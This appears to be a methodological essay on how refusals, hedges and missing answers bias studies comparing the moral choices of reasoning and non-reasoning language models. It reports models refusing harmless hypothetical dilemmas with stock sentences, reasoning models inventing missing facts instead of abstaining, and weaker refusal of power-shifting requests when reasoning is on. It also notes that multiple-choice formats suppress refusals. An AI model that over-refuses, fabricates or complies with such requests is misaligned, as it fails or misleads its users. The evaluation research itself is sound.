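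The study's own data partly conflict with that explanation. The described version also asks "Should I pull the lever?", and GPT-4o answered it every time. If the phrase matters, it seems to matter only when the prompt names the dilemma without describing it. The described and neutral versions printed in the appendix also omit the request for the number of deaths. If the prompts used in the study omitted it too, the simpler task may have contributed to the change. The neutral version asks a different moral question as well, since pulling the lever could be permissible without being what a person should do.

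Another version, "Should you pull the lever?", fits the idea of a hidden default even less well. GPT-4o never refused it and hedged in only 3% of replies, but it answered Yes in 38% and No in 59%. With refusals removed, almost all replies to two other wordings were Yes. A more cautious reading is that GPT-4o had no answer that held across wordings, which is just as damaging to the original comparison.

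GPT-4o-mini is also a weaker counterexample than its 99.2% suggests. A control version asks whether the user should *not* pull the lever and offers the answers "Yes, don't pull the lever" and "No, pull the lever". A model that favours pulling should answer No, as o3-mini did in all 100 runs and o3 did in 89. GPT-4o-mini answered Yes in 91. Its earlier answers may therefore owe more to a bias for the word "yes", of the kind Huang describes, than to a preference for saving the five people. Himmelreich admits that it is unclear what to make of this model. The objection to the trolley finding still holds without GPT-4o-mini, because GPT-4o's answers changed so much.

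### Why part of the footbridge finding survived

In the footbridge dilemma, the reasoning models often failed to answer. On the original prompt, GPT-4o almost always said No, while o3-mini refused 88.5% of the time and o3 refused 52.4% of the time in the larger test. These refusals may have hidden a difference between the models, whereas missing answers exaggerated the difference on the trolley problem.

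The described version supports that suspicion. o3-mini stopped refusing and said Yes in 71 of 100 runs, while GPT-4o said No in all 100. Both models answered in every run, so refusal cannot explain the 71-point gap. o3 said Yes in 43 runs and still refused in 30. This is why Himmelreich accepts the footbridge finding in part and thinks the original prompt greatly understated it.

The part that still holds is narrow, though. On the neutral version, o3 hardly refused, but it answered Yes in only 9% of replies and No in 88%. o3-mini split 53 to 47 on the same version. GPT-4o-mini, which does not reason first, had the highest Yes rate in any footbridge test, 92%, but its behaviour on the control version makes that figure hard to interpret.

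It is also unclear what answers the refusals replaced. When the prompt asked for "No or Yes", o3's refusals fell from 55% to 28%, its No answers rose from 40% to 66%, and its Yes answers rose only from 5% to 6%. On the described version, Yes answers rose by 38 percentage points and No answers fell by 13. Inferring the missing answers from a rewording would therefore give opposite results in these two cases.

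Himmelreich concludes from the trolley results that reasoning made the answers more robust, not more utilitarian. This is true of o3 and o3-mini on the trolley problem, where their Yes rates stayed between 86% and 100%. On the footbridge problem, however, GPT-4o's answers were steady while o3-mini's Yes rate ranged from 2% to 71%, so reasoning does not always make answers more robust. Madur compared five newer models and found that they still disagree about the footbridge. Madur's version asks whether "you" should push the stranger but records the verdict as permissible or not permissible, which merges two questions that o3-mini and o3 answered differently.

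### The same model nine days later

The two tables give different Yes rates for GPT-4o on the original trolley prompt. The rate was 30.3% in the large test on 5 March 2026 and 14% in the rewording test on 14 March. Both tests used the same model version, prompt and settings. With these sample sizes, chance would produce a difference this large less than once in a thousand tries. The rate also stayed between 30.0% and 30.4% in each quarter of the first test.

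Most of the change was in how often GPT-4o answered, with hedges and refusals together rising from 49% to 69%. Among valid answers, the Yes share was 57% in the 2025 study, 59% on 5 March and 45% on 14 March. The last figure comes from 31 answers and has a margin of error of about 18 points. The data are therefore compatible with GPT-4o keeping the same balance between Yes and No while answering less often. This would also explain why Pfeffer and colleagues recorded 11 points more Yes answers than the replication did.

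The cause is unknown. Himmelreich suggests that OpenAI may have changed a safety filter that runs outside the model, but cannot rule out other changes to the system that serves it. Each OpenAI reply includes a code, the system fingerprint, that identifies the configuration that produced it. Himmelreich did not record this code but advises others to. A researcher who had run the direct arm on 5 March and the reasoning arm on 14 March could have found a 16-point "effect" of reasoning that was due entirely to the difference in dates.

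### How reasoning changes refusals in general

Better evidence on reasoning and refusal comes from models that can run with or without reasoning. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* includes four such models and tested each in both modes on the same 200 harmful requests. GPT-5.5 judged whether each response delivered what the user had asked for, regardless of what the response claimed to be doing. Its labels matched human annotators' labels on 95 of 100 test cases. In the table below, bare refusals gave no reason, and ethics-based refusals cited harm, illegality or the wrongness of the request. Both are shown as percentages of the model's refusals.

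| Model | Refused, reasoning off | Refused, reasoning on | Bare, off → on | Ethics-based, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 68.0% | 67.0% | 6.6 → 6.7 | 86.8 → 87.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 63.0% | 61.5% | 18.3 → 8.9 | 75.4 → 82.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.5% | 85.0% | 4.1 → 1.8 | 91.8 → 91.2 |
| GPT-5.3 | 87.5% | 88.5% | 9.1 → 14.7 | 86.9 → 80.2 |

No refusal rate changed by more than 1.5 percentage points, or three requests out of 200. The wording of refusals changed more, though in no consistent direction. With reasoning on, Qwen3-32B gave moral reasons more often, while GPT-5.3 gave them less often. Qwen3-32B also recommended what it presented as a better course in 61% of its refusals, up from 48%. A rule that matches stock apologies could therefore detect more refusals in one condition than in the other even when the true rates are equal.

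A model's total refusal rate can also stay stable while the requests it refuses change. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B's refusal rate rose from 80% to 100% on privacy requests but fell from 70% to 38% on requests about weapons capable of mass harm. Each category had only about ten requests, so some of this is probably noise. In a value study, a change like this could produce an artifact that would go unnoticed if valid-answer rates were equal.

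Other work has found larger effects. *PowerBench* (2026) tested eight models on requests that would shift power and found that they refused less with reasoning on. The odds of refusal, meaning refusals divided by non-refusals, fell to 0.31 times their value without reasoning at the first effort level and 0.21 times at the second. A model that refuses half of such requests without reasoning would then refuse about 24% and 17%, respectively. The estimates are rough, with 95% intervals of 0.11 to 0.88 and 0.08 to 0.54, but both intervals are entirely below 1, the value for no change. In *UtilityBench* (2026), reasoning also led four models to answer a larger share of questions and lowered their accuracy on the ones they should have refused.

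The choice of requests may explain the disagreement. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* kept only requests that a safety classifier had labelled unsafe, and a model needs little thought to turn down a plain request for malware. Reasoning can make more difference when a request is borderline. This explanation is an inference, since no one has run both sets of requests on the same models. A moral dilemma that mentions killing but asks for nothing dangerous is probably closer to the borderline cases, so the 1.5-point limit may not apply to it. The evidence from prompted reasoning is less worrying. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) added "Let's think step by step" to harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and refusal rates rose slightly in some cases and fell slightly in others.

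Reasoning notes can affect whether a model refuses. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026) had four open models write five separate sets of notes for each of 2,446 harmful or borderline prompts, then five answers from each set. A judge scored every answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). Answers to a prompt agreed much more closely when they followed the same set of notes, which would not happen if the models always decided whether to refuse before writing the notes. The average spread (standard deviation) of the scores fell from 0.212 to 0.108 for a small DeepSeek model built on Llama, and from 0.045 to 0.003 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

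Some of that fall comes from group size, because groups of five answers tend to show less spread than the full 25 even if the notes have no effect. But group size can't explain why, on certain prompts, the model refused every time after one set of notes and complied every time after another. A reasoning arm that reuses a single set of notes for many answers would therefore give a misleading refusal rate, so each run needs fresh notes.

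*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) reports that models refuse less often when a question is multiple-choice. A study that offers lettered options in only one arm would therefore create a difference in refusal rates even if reasoning had no effect.

### Whether a refusal is a moral stance

Some readers will object to treating refusals as a measurement problem. A person who will not say whether to push a man off a bridge may be expressing a conviction, for instance that nobody should settle such a question by counting lives. If a model's refusal is like that, a change from refusing to answering is itself a value shift, and a researcher who discards refusals loses evidence about the model's values. The reasons models give for refusing lend this objection some support. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, 70% of all refusals appealed to ethics, as did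 92% of those from Claude Opus 4.6. Pfeffer and colleagues similarly allow that a model may hedge because it recognizes that the dilemma is ambiguous.

Himmelreich replies that a moral stance should survive a neutral rewording, and that GPT-4o's refusals did not. The described version asks for exactly the same advice as the original, and GPT-4o gave it in all 100 runs. A principled reluctance to advise would have led it to refuse there too. The "Is it morally permissible?" wording is weaker evidence, because a defender of the objection could answer that it is a different request. Someone might decline to tell a stranger to pull the lever and still be willing to judge the act in the abstract.

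The form of GPT-4o's refusals is also evidence that they don't express a conviction. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, 92% of its refusals gave no reason, and 72% of those were the same sentence, word for word. Other refusals result from a misunderstanding. In 28 of its footbridge replies, o1-mini treated the question as a real emergency and directed the user to mental health services.

o3's footbridge refusals are a harder case. It refused 55% of the time on the original prompt and 30% on the described version, both of which ask for advice, but only 3% when the question was whether pushing is permissible. A reluctance to tell someone to kill would produce roughly this pattern. However, o3's refusals also fell by almost half when "Yes or No" became "No or Yes", and no moral view depends on the order of those words. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) found a similar sensitivity in a task with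 much lower stakes, judging whether a text is offensive. Several models refused more when the prompt did not insist on an answer, and Llama 3 8B then refused 54.64% of the time.

The rewording test disqualifies many answers as well as refusals. o3 answered Yes to pushing the man 43% of the time on one version and 9% on another, and GPT-4o's support for pulling the lever ranged from 14% to 100%. If GPT-4o's refusals don't count as a moral stance because they change with the wording, neither do these answers. Passing the test isn't enough either, since a crude filter that blocked every prompt containing "push" would refuse consistently without any moral view behind it. A refusal can reasonably be taken to express a value if it persists across wordings and answer orders and gives reasons that fit the case. GPT-4o's refusals on the trolley problem do not persist, so they don't meet this standard,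 and it would be a mistake to count them as votes against pulling the lever.

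## How much missing answers can explain

If GPT-4o's refusals are not votes against pulling the lever, a researcher can treat them as survey statisticians would, as missing data, meaning answers that might have gone either way but were not recorded. Hedges and unreadable replies can be treated the same way. The researcher can then calculate how much of a gap between two arms the missing answers could explain.

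### Three ways to report a choice

For one arm, let y be the share of all responses recorded as option B, n the share recorded as option A, and m the share with no valid answer, so that y + n + m = 1. A researcher can report B's rate in three ways:

- as a share of all responses: y
- as a share of valid answers: y / (y + n)
- as worst-case limits: from y to y + m

The first clinic example had 20 refusals in 100 runs. Its first two rates were 48% and 60%, and its limits were 48% and 68%.

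The share of all responses describes what users will see without any assumption. Using it to estimate how often the model favours B requires assuming that every missing answer would have been A. Using the share of valid answers requires assuming that the missing answers would have split between A and B as the recorded ones did. The lower limit counts every missing answer as A, and the upper limit counts every one as B. These limits rest only on the assumptions that each missing answer would have been A or B and that the recorded answers are correct. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) shows that the limits can widen to 0% and 100% if recorded answers may also be wrong in unknown ways.

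These limits are often called Manski bounds, after the economist Charles Manski. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) explains them with Manski's 1989 example of a study that interviews homeless people and looks for them again six months later to see who has a home. The researchers cannot find everyone, and the people they miss may differ from those they find. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran had already tried the idea on surveys in 1953 but gave it up because the results were often too cautious to be useful.

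For a comparison, the researcher sets the two arms against each other at opposite extremes:

lowest gap = y(reasoning) − [y(direct) + m(direct)]

highest gap = [y(reasoning) + m(reasoning)] − y(direct)

If reasoning raises B's share of all responses by more than the share of direct-arm responses with missing answers, missing answers alone cannot explain the rise. For a fall, the limit is the share of reasoning-arm responses with missing answers.

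In the textbook use of these limits, the range for a treatment's effect always includes zero, because each person either gets the treatment or does not, so one of their two outcomes is always missing. A researcher can run a language model repeatedly in both modes, so only the invalid answers are missing and the range can exclude zero. More runs reduce the sampling error, but only a lower share of missing answers or a further assumption can narrow the limits.

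### The trolley gap

In the rewording test, GPT-4o answered the original trolley prompt with 14 Yes, 17 No and 69 replies that were neither. o3 gave 86 Yes and 14 that were neither. The gap in Yes answers is 72 points over all responses and 55 points among valid answers, where GPT-4o's share is 45% (14 of 31) and o3's is 100%. Depending on how the missing answers would have split between Yes and No, GPT-4o's share could be anywhere from 14% to 83% and o3's from 86% to 100%, so the gap could be between 3 and 86 points.

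Missing answers can therefore explain up to 69 of the 72 points. They can't explain the other three because GPT-4o answered No 17 times, which caps its Yes share at 83% whatever the missing replies would have been. For the share to reach 83%, GPT-4o would have had to reply in every case where its answer would be No, but in only 17% of cases where it would be Yes. For refusals to have hidden a utilitarian default, as Himmelreich suggests, the pattern would have to be close to this one.

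With 100 runs per model, the margin of error on the lowest gap is about 10 points, so those 3 points could be due to chance. The tests with 1,000 runs give more precise results. The table compares GPT-4o with a reasoning model in each case. Gaps are in percentage points, and a positive number means the reasoning model answered Yes more often.

| Prompt | Reasoning model | Runs per model | Gap, all responses | Gap, valid answers | Worst-case limits |
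|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley, original (2025 study) | o1-mini | 1,000 | 57.7 | 42.5 | 29.9 to 58.5 |
| Trolley, original (5 March 2026) | o3 | 1,000 | 56.9 | 40.6 | 7.9 to 69.7 |
| Trolley, original (14 March 2026) | o3 | 100 | 72 | 55 | 3 to 86 |
| Trolley, "Should you pull the lever?" | o3 | 100 | 58 | 61 | 55 to 62 |
| Trolley, described | o3 | 100 | −6 | 0 | −6 to 0 |
| Footbridge, original (2025 study) | o1-mini | 1,000 | 40.1 | 67.4 | 29.1 to 80.6 |
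| Footbridge, original (14 March 2026) | o3-mini | 100 | 2 | 14 | −1 to 88 |
| Footbridge, described | o3-mini | 100 | 71 | 71 | 71 to 71 |

On the original trolley prompt, the limits exclude zero in all three tests, and in the two larger ones they still do after allowing for sampling error. For that wording, it is sound to conclude that GPT-4o was less willing than the reasoning models to recommend pulling the lever, however it would have answered the prompts it refused. But the gap is between −6 and 0 on the described version, and between 55 and 62 on "Should you pull the lever?" Few answers are missing from either test, so both ranges are narrow, and they do not overlap.

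Worst-case limits account for missing answers to a particular prompt, but not for a misleading prompt. A claim that reasoning makes models more utilitarian covers many prompt wordings, so it needs a worst-case range for each one.

### The footbridge answers that moved only the denominator

When the wording changed from "Yes or No" to "No or Yes" on the footbridge dilemma, o3-mini's No answers rose from 12 to 46 out of 100 responses, and its refusals fell from 86 to 52. Its Yes answers stayed at 2% of all responses but fell from 14% of valid answers (2 of 14) to 4% (2 of 48).

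A paper that reported only valid answers would show a drop in the model's support for pushing the man, although the model recommended pushing him just as often as before. The drop could also be due to chance, since two Yes answers out of 14 are compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 43%. If the model would have answered No in place of the 34 refusals that disappeared, the 14% was too high, but the two rows don't show that it would have.

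The share of Yes answers could be anywhere from 2% to 88% for the original order and from 2% to 54% for the reversed one, so the change could be anything from a fall of 86 points to a rise of 52. That range is too wide to support a conclusion about these two prompts, but the limits are useful for comparing each with a third, the described version. o3-mini said Yes to that version in 71 runs, which is within the limits for the original order but above those for the reversed one. Refusals could therefore explain the whole difference between the original and described versions, but not all of the difference between the reversed and described versions. At least 17 points of the latter must come from something else, with a margin of error of about 13 points.

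### When it is safe to drop missing answers

Suppose a model leans towards B with probability p. Let a(B) be the chance that it gives a valid answer when it leans towards B, and a(A) the chance when it leans towards A. The odds of B among valid answers are then

[p / (1 − p)] × [a(B) / a(A)].

Dropping the missing answers gives the right share only if a(B) equals a(A), that is, if the model is equally likely to answer whichever way it leans. This condition doesn't depend on how many answers are missing. If a model fails to answer 70% of the time at random, the share among its remaining answers is still right. Losing only 10% of the answers makes the share wrong if they are all on the same side.

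A comparison can tolerate somewhat more. If a(B)/a(A) is the same in both arms, each arm's odds are wrong by the same factor, so the ratio between them is still correct. For example, if a model declines half the time when it leans towards B in both arms, a true rise from 60% to 75% appears as a rise from 43% to 60%. Both percentages are too low, but the odds of B still double. However, reasoning may change which answers a model withholds, and then the factors no longer match.

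Statisticians call data "missing completely at random" when the gaps have no systematic cause. *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines* (2025) treated missing answers this way when language models sometimes broke off while filling in a questionnaire on study habits. The breaks seemed to come from token limits and formatting failures, and an item's position was unrelated to its answer. This argument is weaker when a model with reasoning turned on runs out of tokens, because it may write more reasoning on close dilemmas and so leave more of them unanswered.

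A weaker condition, "missing at random", allows missing answers to have a cause as long as the researcher records it and adjusts for it. In a value study, the most obvious cause is the question. Suppose half the dilemmas are everyday ones, where the model picks B 80% of the time, and half involve a death, where it picks B 20% of the time. Reasoning changes neither figure, but in the direct arm the model refuses to answer in 40 of the 50 runs on dilemmas that involve a death. B then makes up 42 of that arm's 60 valid answers, or 70%, compared with 50% in the reasoning arm. The apparent 20-point fall with reasoning comes entirely from the mix of questions answered. Calculating B's share for each type of dilemma and then averaging the two gives 50% in both arms.

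This repair works only if, within each question, whether the model answers is unrelated to which answer it would give. This assumption cannot be tested from the data, because the test would require the missing answers. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* calls the assumption "non-refutable" for this reason.

Knowing why answers are missing can still narrow the limits. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016), a study of HIV prevalence in Malawi, separates data missing for reasons connected with the outcome from data missing for other reasons. In the clinic example, suppose that 12 of the 20 missing replies were server errors and 8 were refusals. The researcher can drop the 12 and apply the limits to the other 88 runs. B's share then lies between 55% (48/88) and 64% (56/88), instead of between 48% and 68%.

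### What published studies do

Most value studies exclude missing answers. *GYROval* left out refusals and unreadable outputs, which made up 1.79% of its English data, 2.07% of its Russian data and 2.53% of a run at a second temperature. Only 51 of the 148,500 English responses were explicit refusals. Its main scores average the share for each question, so missing answers don't change the mix of questions, except for four models that had no usable answers to some questions. So few answers were missing that they could hardly move the overall scores by more than about two points.

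*GYROval* also checked its results by giving each missing response the most common answer to that question. This is a mild check when few answers are missing, but a poor general method. In the clinic example, it counts all 20 refusals as B and gives 68%, the upper limit. With two options, the result is always one end of the range.

In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models to rate people, for instance as job candidates, from short descriptions. They kept only replies that contained a valid number on the scale, because turning free text into a number would have taken too much interpretation. Many of the discarded replies were rambling text from models without instruction training. A few came from instruction-trained models that declined to make a hiring decision, and these refusals are more likely than the rambling replies to depend on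 who the candidate was.

Some studies set a minimum number of valid answers. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) required at least 10% of the simulated responses to a question to be valid and did not replace the invalid ones. A question with exactly 10% valid responses would have limits 90 percentage points apart.

Pate, He and colleagues (2026) used a stricter rule in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*. They repeated four experiments on political opinion with ten models, one reasoning and one non-reasoning from each of five families, and dropped a model from an analysis if more than 10% of its answers were missing in any condition. The rule removed reasoning models 11 times and non-reasoning models 7 times, out of 20 possible cases each, and removed Claude 4.5 Haiku from all four experiments. The information in the prompt often affected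 whether a model answered, so answers were not missing at random. A comparison of reasoning and non-reasoning models after these exclusions would partly reflect which models were left.

Dropping whole questions has a similar effect. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, scored ten models from 0 to 1 on how closely their answers matched those of European survey respondents. Refusal rates ran from 0.8% for Mistral Large to 20.8% for Claude Opus 4.7, and one Mistral model refused 9.5% of the time at medium reasoning effort and 11.2% at high. To compare the models on the same questions, they kept only those that every model had answered, which removed eight, mostly on controversial topics or specific institutions. GPT-5.5's score fell from 0.607 to 0.581, while Claude Opus 4.7's fell only from 0.746 to 0.745. They report both sets of scores. In a comparison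 of reasoning modes, the same rule would discard the questions that a model answers only when it reasons.

When Pfeffer and colleagues dropped refusals, they kept hedges in the denominator, so o1-mini's footbridge figure was 60%. It would have been 40% if they had counted all responses and 67% if they had counted only valid answers. Under their rule, the result depends on how the researcher distinguishes refusals from hedges. Himmelreich's two ways of sorting GPT-4o's 1,000 trolley replies would give a Yes share of 35% or 54% from the same number of Yes answers.

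None of these studies assigns missing answers at random or counts them as wrong. Random assignment adds half the missing share to each option, which pulls every result towards 50%. On the 14 March trolley replies, it would give GPT-4o 48.5% and o3 93%, a gap of 44.5 points. Counting a missing answer as wrong makes sense for a mathematics problem, but a moral dilemma has no answer key. Reporting Yes as a share of all responses has the same arithmetic effect, because each refusal lowers the Yes rate.

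A researcher can also force an answer. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) gave the model OLMo-3 up to 512 tokens to reason about a moral choice, and only 8% of runs finished in time. For the other 92%, the study made the model decide from its unfinished reasoning instead of dropping those runs. This supplies the missing answers, but it measures choices made after interrupted reasoning.

Worst-case limits are less common, and the clearest example comes from outside value research. Lo (2026), in *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum*, tested whether a renter's name or housing voucher changed the apartments that models recommended. For GPT-5.6 Luna, 4.74% of replies were unreadable when the prompt gave no such cue and 2.37% when it included one of the names, a difference too large to be due to chance. Lo therefore calculated worst-case limits by filling in every failed reply with extreme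 values in both directions. For one name, the estimated change in the excess rent of the recommended apartments was −$3.30 a month, with limits of −$79 and +$108.

Missing replies could have created the finding of no difference. Lo rules this out because every such range includes zero, but a range from −$79 to +$108 is also compatible with a difference of $100 a month that the failed replies concealed. The range is wide even though few replies failed, because a single missing rent can be hundreds of dollars from the average. By contrast, losing 5% of an arm's answers in a forced choice leaves its rate uncertain by only 5 points.

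## Hedging and declining to pick

Researchers often put all hedges in one category, although different hedges indicate different things about a model's values, and some would be valid answers if the options included them. The table uses the clinic dilemma to separate five kinds of hedge.

| Response | Example | Valid if the menu includes |
|---|---|---|
| "It depends" | "Keep the promise if the nurse made it on the clinic's behalf. Otherwise, treat the two." | "Depends" |
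| Stated indifference | "The two courses are equally good." | "No preference" |
| Neutral or middle option | "4", on a scale from 1 (keep the promise) to 7 (break it) | A midpoint or a "skip" option |
| Random choice | "Toss a coin to decide who gets the machine." | "Decide randomly" |
| Abstention | "You haven't said how likely each treatment is to work, so I can't answer." | "Not enough information" |

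None of these is a valid answer when the prompt offers only A and B. "I'm picking at random: A" would be valid because it names an option, but the choice may still reflect a preference. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2026) had models choose between options that differed in gender, race or religion, and found that the choices models described as random were far from evenly split.

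A small change to the dilemma can distinguish some of these responses. Suppose half-night treatments would save three patients instead of two. If the model was exactly indifferent before and gives any weight to the number of patients saved, it should now favour breaking the promise. If it chose a coin toss because everyone deserves an equal chance, it may still choose one. Under expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, a coin toss between two outcomes is never better than the better of the two. A model that prefers the toss to both outcomes must therefore give weight to the procedure itself. An "it depends" reply may state a precise value with a condition attached. A middle option can mean any of the other four responses.

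Counting hedging and declining to pick as one category hides movement between them. *Confirming Our Biases?* (2026) codes every reply that commits to neither yes nor no as "balanced reasoning" and tests whether the share of such replies differs from 50%. If reasoning changed every "it depends" to "toss a coin", that share would stay the same.

A menu with too few neutral options causes the same problem. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, offered models "A", "B" or "Indifferent". Asked to choose between $105 tomorrow and $100 today, Qwen3-8B wrote in its notes that it could not decide without knowing the interest rate, then abstained by answering "Indifferent". Asked to choose between $20 and $30, it settled on "Indifferent" in its notes because an AI cannot receive money, but answered B.

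The label matters because Tak and colleagues tested whether models obey the axioms of rational choice. They found that models obeyed them more often with reasoning on. One axiom, completeness, requires a chooser either to rank any two options or to treat them as equal, so answering "I can't compare these" violates it. If "Indifferent" is the only neutral option, a model that can't compare the two may choose it and look more coherent than it is.

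### Adding or removing a neutral option

A neutral option changes the measured preference whenever the model uses it more on some questions than on others. Suppose a researcher asks about 100 dilemmas. The model firmly prefers B in 30 and A in 10. The other 60 are near-ties that split evenly in a forced choice, so B gets 60 of the 100 answers.

Now the researcher adds "No preference", and the model picks it for all 60 near-ties. B's share of the answers that name a side rises to 75% (30 of 40), while its share of all responses falls to 30%. If both arms offer the option but only the reasoning arm uses it, reasoning appears to raise support for B by 15 percentage points or lower it by 30, depending on the denominator, even though the model's preferences haven't changed. Both sets of options can be useful. A forced choice shows what the model does when it has to pick, and adding "No preference"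 shows which side it favors when its preference is firmer. A comparison needs the same options in both arms and a separate count for each neutral option.

Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) show in *Mind the Gap* how much the answer options offered can matter. They ranked 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness, for each of 24 models, once from abstract questions about which of two values matters more and once from choices in 3,000 concrete dilemmas. They measured agreement between the two rankings with a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones.

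When every question forced a choice, the correlation between the values Llama 3.1 405B stated in abstract questions and those it acted on in dilemmas was about 0.2. It rose to about 0.7 when the abstract questions also allowed "Equal Preference" and "Depends" and the researchers left those answers out of the ranking. The researchers think this removed weak preferences that had been adding noise. But when the dilemmas allowed the same two answers, the correlation dropped to around zero or below for many models, because too few choices were left to produce a reliable ranking. A reader who saw only one of these set-ups could conclude either that models act on their stated values or that they ignore them, depending on the set-up.

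Models also differed in which neutral answer they gave. Qwen3-8B mostly chose "Depends", whereas Gemma 3 4B chose "Equal Preference" about 70% of the time. Combining these answers into a single "neutral" category would hide the difference between needing more context and rating the options equally.

Marcuzzi and colleagues asked their questions in both orders and found that models picked a side less often when given a neutral option, but the picks they did make were still heavily skewed. A high rate of neutral answers is therefore poor evidence that a model treats groups equally. Telling models to reason step by step strengthened the skew in direct comparisons between groups.

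### Reasoning and unanswerable questions

Models trained to reason are more likely to give an answer when a question has none. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets that mix ordinary questions with more than 35,000 unanswerable ones. In a typical example, the model must work out how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without being told the dog's weight. Other questions rest on a false premise, concern events after the model's training or depend on personal viewpoint, and one dataset consists of moral dilemmas.

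The study defined abstention broadly, as any response that refrains from answering directly, so both "I don't know" and a reply full of caveats could count. An LLM judge, Llama 3.1 8B, identified abstentions with 88% accuracy on a hand-labelled sample. The main score was the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained.

To isolate the effect of reasoning training, Kirichenko and colleagues compared DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. In each pair, the first is a reasoning model that its developers made from the second, an ordinary model. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They did worse even on mathematics and science questions, where reasoning training helps most, often by inventing the missing facts.

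These pairs are better matched than GPT-4o and o1-mini in the trolley study, but they still compare models with different training, rather than the same model with reasoning turned on and off. The researchers came closer to that in a second test, where they cut off s1.1's notes after various numbers of tokens, from 512 to 4,096. Longer notes made its answers to ordinary questions more accurate, but its abstention rate stayed flat on one dataset and fell on another. Varying the effort setting of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results. The evidence that reasoning training reduces abstention is therefore stronger than the evidence that increasing a given model's reasoning does.

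The judge normally read only the final answer. When it also read the notes, it found more expressions of uncertainty, although the answers that followed were still definite. Counting hedges in the notes will therefore give a higher rate than counting them in the answers.

*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to six model families. It used 500 test questions from AbstentionBench and 500 from QuestBench, which includes school mathematics problems with one quantity removed. The prompt warned that information might be missing and told the model to abstain if so. Even with this warning, the reasoning versions were worse at abstaining than at answering. The ordinary versions were better at abstaining than at answering overall, a result that came mainly from four of the six families.

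The reasoning models usually identified the gap within about the first quarter of their notes, then carried on. Tsvilodub and colleagues retrained four models with a reward for stopping soon after that point. Abstention improved by 14.7% on average and the notes became 44% shorter, with little loss of accuracy on answerable questions. Reasoning therefore does not have to reduce abstention, which depends heavily on what developers reward during training.

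Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, found two ways in which reasoning models fail to abstain. They gave five models mathematics problems with missing or contradictory conditions. A small DeepSeek model abstained least often, on 16.9% of the problems, and Qwen3-14B most often, on 54.2%. In some failures, the model invented facts and answered confidently. In others, it kept reworking the problem until it reached the 10,000-token limit. When the researchers interrupted these longer runs and asked for an answer, more than half could produce "I don't know" at some point. In a value study, a reply that hits the token limit may likewise be an abstention that never reached the visible answer. The researchers did not test the models without reasoning, so their results don't show whether reasoning caused the failures.

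Moral dilemmas differ from arithmetic problems with missing numbers, so these rates don't carry over directly, but the likely mechanism might. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that rewarding models for correct final answers biases them towards giving a definite one. If that bias extends to value questions, the reasoning arm of a forced-choice study will contain fewer hedges than the direct arm.

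### Randomising between two patients

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026), a study of healthcare decisions, found that reasoning made choosing "Decide Randomly" more common when two patients needed the same kidney. The model could also choose Patient A or Patient B. The patients were identical except that Patient B used to drink heavily, abuse drugs or smoke, and a doctor expected both to do equally well after a transplant.

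In an earlier study, 67.6% of human participants gave the kidney to Patient A and 3.2% gave it to Patient B. The 19 model configurations chose to randomise in 82.6% of trials, which was a valid answer because it was one of the listed options. If the only options had been the two patients, the same response would have been a hedge, and discarding hedges would have removed most of the data.

Across the seven models that ran in both modes, randomising rose from 81.5% with thinking off to 88.0% with thinking on. Most of the change came from two models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's choice of Patient A fell from 32.8% to 1.7%, and GPT-5.4-mini's fell from 58.9% to 46.1%. Averaged over all seven models, these two falls come to 6.3 points, which would account for almost all of the 6.5-point rise if those choices became randomising. The other five models chose Patient A in 5% of trials or fewer in both modes,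 so their rates could not fall much further.

The rise is statistically significant across trials (p < 0.001). But these models often repeat the same answer, so ten runs of one question give much less information than ten independent observations. A large change in one model and a moderate change in another are weak evidence for a general claim about reasoning.

The order of the patients was also unbalanced. In the printed prompts, Patient A always comes first and is always the one without the harmful behaviour, and "Decide Randomly" always comes last. Hosseini and colleagues report no version with the patients swapped. A weaker tendency to pick the first option could explain part of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's move away from Patient A, and a tendency to pick the last would look like a commitment to equal chances.

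Position can't be the whole explanation, because changing the case changed the answers a great deal while the order stayed the same. In a version about hip surgery, where smoking raises the risk of complications, DeepSeek-V4-Pro without thinking chose Patient A in 73% of trials, up from 33%. Claude Haiku 4.5 without thinking had randomised in every kidney trial, but it chose Patient A in 85% of the hip trials. However, position has the most influence on close choices, as Buchanan and Foster found with investments, and the choice between two otherwise identical patients is close. How much position contributed to the 31-point fall remains unknown.

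### Fairness or a way to avoid choosing

Hosseini and colleagues interpret the randomising as a considered commitment to equal treatment. On a seven-point scale, the models gave an average rating of 5.6 to the statement that it would be unfair to decide based on Patient B's behaviour, while people gave it 3.9. The models also held Patient B about as responsible for the behaviour as people did, so they had not overlooked it.

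An earlier study by an overlapping team makes it less likely that models are generally reluctant to choose. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) used patients who differed in age, drinking or number of dependants, and added the option to flip a coin. Models rarely chose that option or its replacements, such as "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information", and they expressed indecision much less often than people did.

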